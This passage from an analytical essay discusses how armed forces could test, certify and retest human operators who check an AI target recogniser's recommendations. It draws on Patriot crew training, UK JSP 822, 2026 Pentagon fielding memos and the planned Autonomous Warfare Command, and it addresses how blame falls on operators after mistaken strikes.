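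The length of the test also depends on how rare the errors are. If one recommendation in five is wrong, a test with 29 errors contains 145 recommendations and takes nearly two and a half hours at a minute each. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 48 hours. False labels and missed objects each need a separate sample. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, so 29 errors on pictures of the same bus from the same angle should count as closer to one error than to 29.

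Instructors who can include only five errors in a course can still use them to identify trainees who are clearly struggling, provided nobody treats the result as proof of competence. They could also spread the test over several weeks. Six errors a week for five weeks would give 30, as long as the software and conditions stay the same and the trainee isn't still improving. Or the force could aim to show a lower catch rate, since catching 14 errors without a miss is enough to show a rate of 80%. Instructors can pool a group's results, as in the three-hour watch described earlier, to help judge the course, but not to certify any one trainee.

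Whatever the number, the test also needs a limit on needless overrides, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything.

### What to write down

Hawley and Mares reproduce the battalion's sample forms, one of which lists a soldier's name, the date he joined the unit and the dates he passed each table. A "Sergeant Jones" arrived on 4 April 1994 and passed Table VIII on 10 September and Table XII on 24 October. A commander couldn't tell from this form which software Jones had used, what his scenarios contained or whether his crew had shot at a friendly aircraft.

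The sample form for his crew has the same weakness. It lists a communications operator who reached Table VIII 319 days after arriving, although the programme's limit is 180 days, and it has no space to explain the delay. The dates may be invented, and a unit may keep fuller score sheets elsewhere. But a list of dates like this would satisfy the literal wording of the certification clause in Directive 3000.09.

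A more useful record for an operator of the imaginary recogniser might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and software | Launcher recogniser, version 4.2 |
| Conditions trained | Farmland in daylight, no snow; 20 and 60 seconds per vehicle |
| Conditions not trained | Night, snow, jammed video |
| Wrong labels caught | 45 of 46 |
| Unmarked people and vehicles found | 12 of 20 |
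| Needless overrides | 9 of 184 sound recommendations |
| Test material | Set C, new to this trainee |
| Instructor and examiner | Two names, from different units |
| Finding | Certified to check labels; needs a second person to search unmarked areas |
| Expiry | At the next software version, or after six months if that is sooner |

A commander planning a night mission could see from this record that the operator has never practised at night. An overall score would hide the operator's weakness at finding unmarked people. Commanders who authorise these systems should have a similar record, listing the search areas and time limits they have set in simulation instead of the labels an operator has checked.

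JSP 822 requires training organisations to keep quality records, and recommends that they be legible, easy to identify and retrievable. These records are meant to show that the training system works, so a force also needs separate records of what individual operators can do.

### When a certificate should lapse

The UK Ministry of Defence requires its organisations to examine whether they need new or amended training when equipment, doctrine, organisation, policy or legislation changes. Poor performance and improvements to equipment already in service are also recognised reasons for a training needs analysis. The ministry generally expects an analysis when a change will significantly affect training resources, so a small software update may not seem to qualify, even if it changes which buses the software misclassifies as launchers.

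How much retraining a crew needs after a software update depends more on which errors change than on the size of the update. Suppose engineers run the old and new versions on 1,000 recordings whose contents they know. Each version makes 40 errors, so the accuracy is the same, but they share only 25 of them. The new version makes 15 errors that the crew has never practised catching. Instructors can build a short session around these and retest the crew, without repeating the whole course. If all 40 errors are the same, the crew probably needs only a notice that the version number has changed.

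The force should also test crews when they move to a new theatre, because the vehicles, terrain, rules and share of real targets will differ. The Patriot certification before overseas missions is a good model. After an incident, the force should retrain every crew that uses the same version, not just the one that made the mistake, because the others might have made it too.

Time alone is also a reason to retest operators. The Patriot battalion's documents describe air battle skills as "highly perishable", and Hawley and Mares advise repeating the basics if a new soldier has waited more than about a month between the school and crew training. To decide how long a certificate should last, a force can retest some operators after three months and others after six, then set the expiry date before scores fall below the standard.

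### From operating logs back to the course

The U.S. Army developed its *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* in response to feedback from commanders and problems that recurred in the 2003 Iraq war. Logs from AI systems could make using combat experience to improve training faster and more detailed, because they can record every recommendation, what the operator looked at and what the operator decided.

Crews seldom learn what a rejected vehicle was, so instructors who use only confirmed cases will mostly have examples of vehicles that crews attacked. A force could correct for this by having analysts check a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations against later images and other intelligence. If, for example, they find that 60 of 200 rejected vehicles were real launchers, the next course should include more practice at recognising valid targets. If they find that six of 200 accepted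 targets were timber lorries, those six recordings should go into the next test.

New recordings are valuable because trainees start to recognise and game the old ones. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group. Each test contains 29 or more errors, so a school will use up its recordings quickly.

Crews also have to be willing to report their doubts. If commanders use the logs mainly to punish people for lost targets, operators will learn to avoid overrides. It would be sensible to remove names from the recordings instructors receive, except where a crew needs individual help.

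### What outsiders can see

Much of the procedure is public. Anyone can download JSP 822 from the UK Ministry of Defence's page *Defence direction and guidance for training and education (JSP 822)* (2025). The U.S. Army's *Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP)* (2022) for the Patriot Top Gun course sets out what students must do to graduate, how they can make up for failures and how a faculty board reviews difficult cases.

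Evidence on whether the procedure works is much harder to find. Britain keeps its authorisation templates and list of requirements authorities on an internal network. American scenarios for Patriot certification contain classified details of real enemies and the system's capabilities. No armed force appears to publish how many machine errors its certified operators catch, or how often crews fail.

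Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because an enemy who knew which decoys fooled a crew would build more of them. But Graves and colleagues built an unclassified Patriot trainer around a fictional mission in the southeastern United States, with enemy capabilities taken from open sources. Soldiers who tried it reported significant improvement in six of the eleven areas they rated. These self-ratings don't show that anyone made better decisions, but they suggest that people can practise judgement without secret data. A force could also publish its pass rates and the number of seeded errors in its tests without revealing the errors.

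### Faster approvals and a new American command

In 2026 the Pentagon began to change how fast weapons reach crews and who trains people to use them. On 28 September, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed a memorandum to field counter-drone systems faster. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

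Under a principle in the same memorandum, buying or delivering a system doesn't count as success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends on training as well as people, policies and permissions. A commander who receives an interceptor but no trained crew could therefore report that the job is unfinished.

The deadlines may influence practice more than the principle does. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. ExecutiveGov mentions no comparable deadline or required standard for training. If a system arrives within weeks and a proper test takes months to design, the course will probably consist of whatever the manufacturer can teach in a few days. Giving crews the same kind of limited approval as the equipment could reduce that risk. A crew that passed a short test could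 use the interceptor only in daylight and away from civilian flight paths until it completed a longer test.

The larger change is the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, along with Project Agincourt, the team that is to set it up. An internal memo of 30 November lists the deadlines, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported:

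| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The command doesn't exist yet. According to National Law Review, the president could create it under existing law, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with its own career fields and authority over operational testing, but this provision may not be in the final law.

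The Army acted first, on 1 October 2026, when its acting secretary ordered an expansion of the career fields for unmanned systems and robotics and the creation of autonomous units, including some for training. The same guidance calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

Hawley found that people in Patriot units moved on before they became proficient, a problem that a career field could solve. Someone who spends ten years supervising autonomous systems has time for 31 months of preparation, and they could carry a standard record from one unit to the next. But each new field needs a job analysis first. If the services rush these analyses, they may list easily observed tasks, such as launching, steering and maintaining a drone, and leave out refusing its recommendations.

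National Law Review names a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If that task force also sets the standard for passing, it will be assessing its own work while under pressure to deploy. Britain separates setting training requirements from delivering the training, an approach that would be worth copying here.

### Who gets the blame

Many people who study automation worry that certificates will mainly protect institutions. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

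A certificate could make it easier to blame operators for failures they had no way of noticing. For example, an operator might sign a form confirming that they understand the recogniser's limitations, then approve a strike on a bus six months later, after an update that nobody explained to them. The force could then produce the form and ask why a certified operator didn't notice the mistake. The Tornado case shows that the problem is real, because the Patriot crew could not tell from inside their van that the aircraft's transponder had failed.

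But good records can also direct attention to decisions made above the crew's level. If a crew met every requirement and still shot down a friendly aircraft, investigators have to ask whether the requirements were adequate, as the Army's board did when it criticised the standard. British records should make such questions easier to pursue, because they identify who authorised the assessment and should show whether anyone judged a gap in training to be an acceptable risk. If an organisation departs from a recommendation in the policy, the UK Ministry of Defence holds a senior official responsible for the risk. Similar records from procurement could show that testers had reported a fault before the weapon reached the crew.

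Records can support accountability after a weapon's use only if they survive and investigators can get them. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a Dutch master's thesis based on three policy documents and eleven interviews with people in operational, legal and technical jobs in and around the Royal Netherlands Army, identifies three weak points: the difficulty of reviewing an autonomous weapon's legality thoroughly before use, the delegation of targeting authority to weapons that can't reliably meet the requirements of international humanitarian law, and accountability after use. Schipper finds that the law and lines of responsibility are deeply embedded in the army's culture, so these weak points can't simply be put down to indifference. Eleven interviews in and around one army can't show how common the weak points are elsewhere.

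The thesis also quotes a definition from Dutch government advisers, who count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can stop the attack after launch. With such a weapon, an operator's certificate would do little to help investigators decide who was at fault. They would need the training record of the commander who decided to launch it, and American policy doesn't require anyone to keep that record.

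A force can also check whether its operators could reasonably have caught an error. After a mistaken strike, it could include the recording in an ordinary test for 30 other certified operators, with the same display and time limit, and without telling them where it came from. If 27 of them also approve the strike, punishing the first operator won't prevent the same error from happening again, and the force should look at the software, the training course or the time it allows for each decision.
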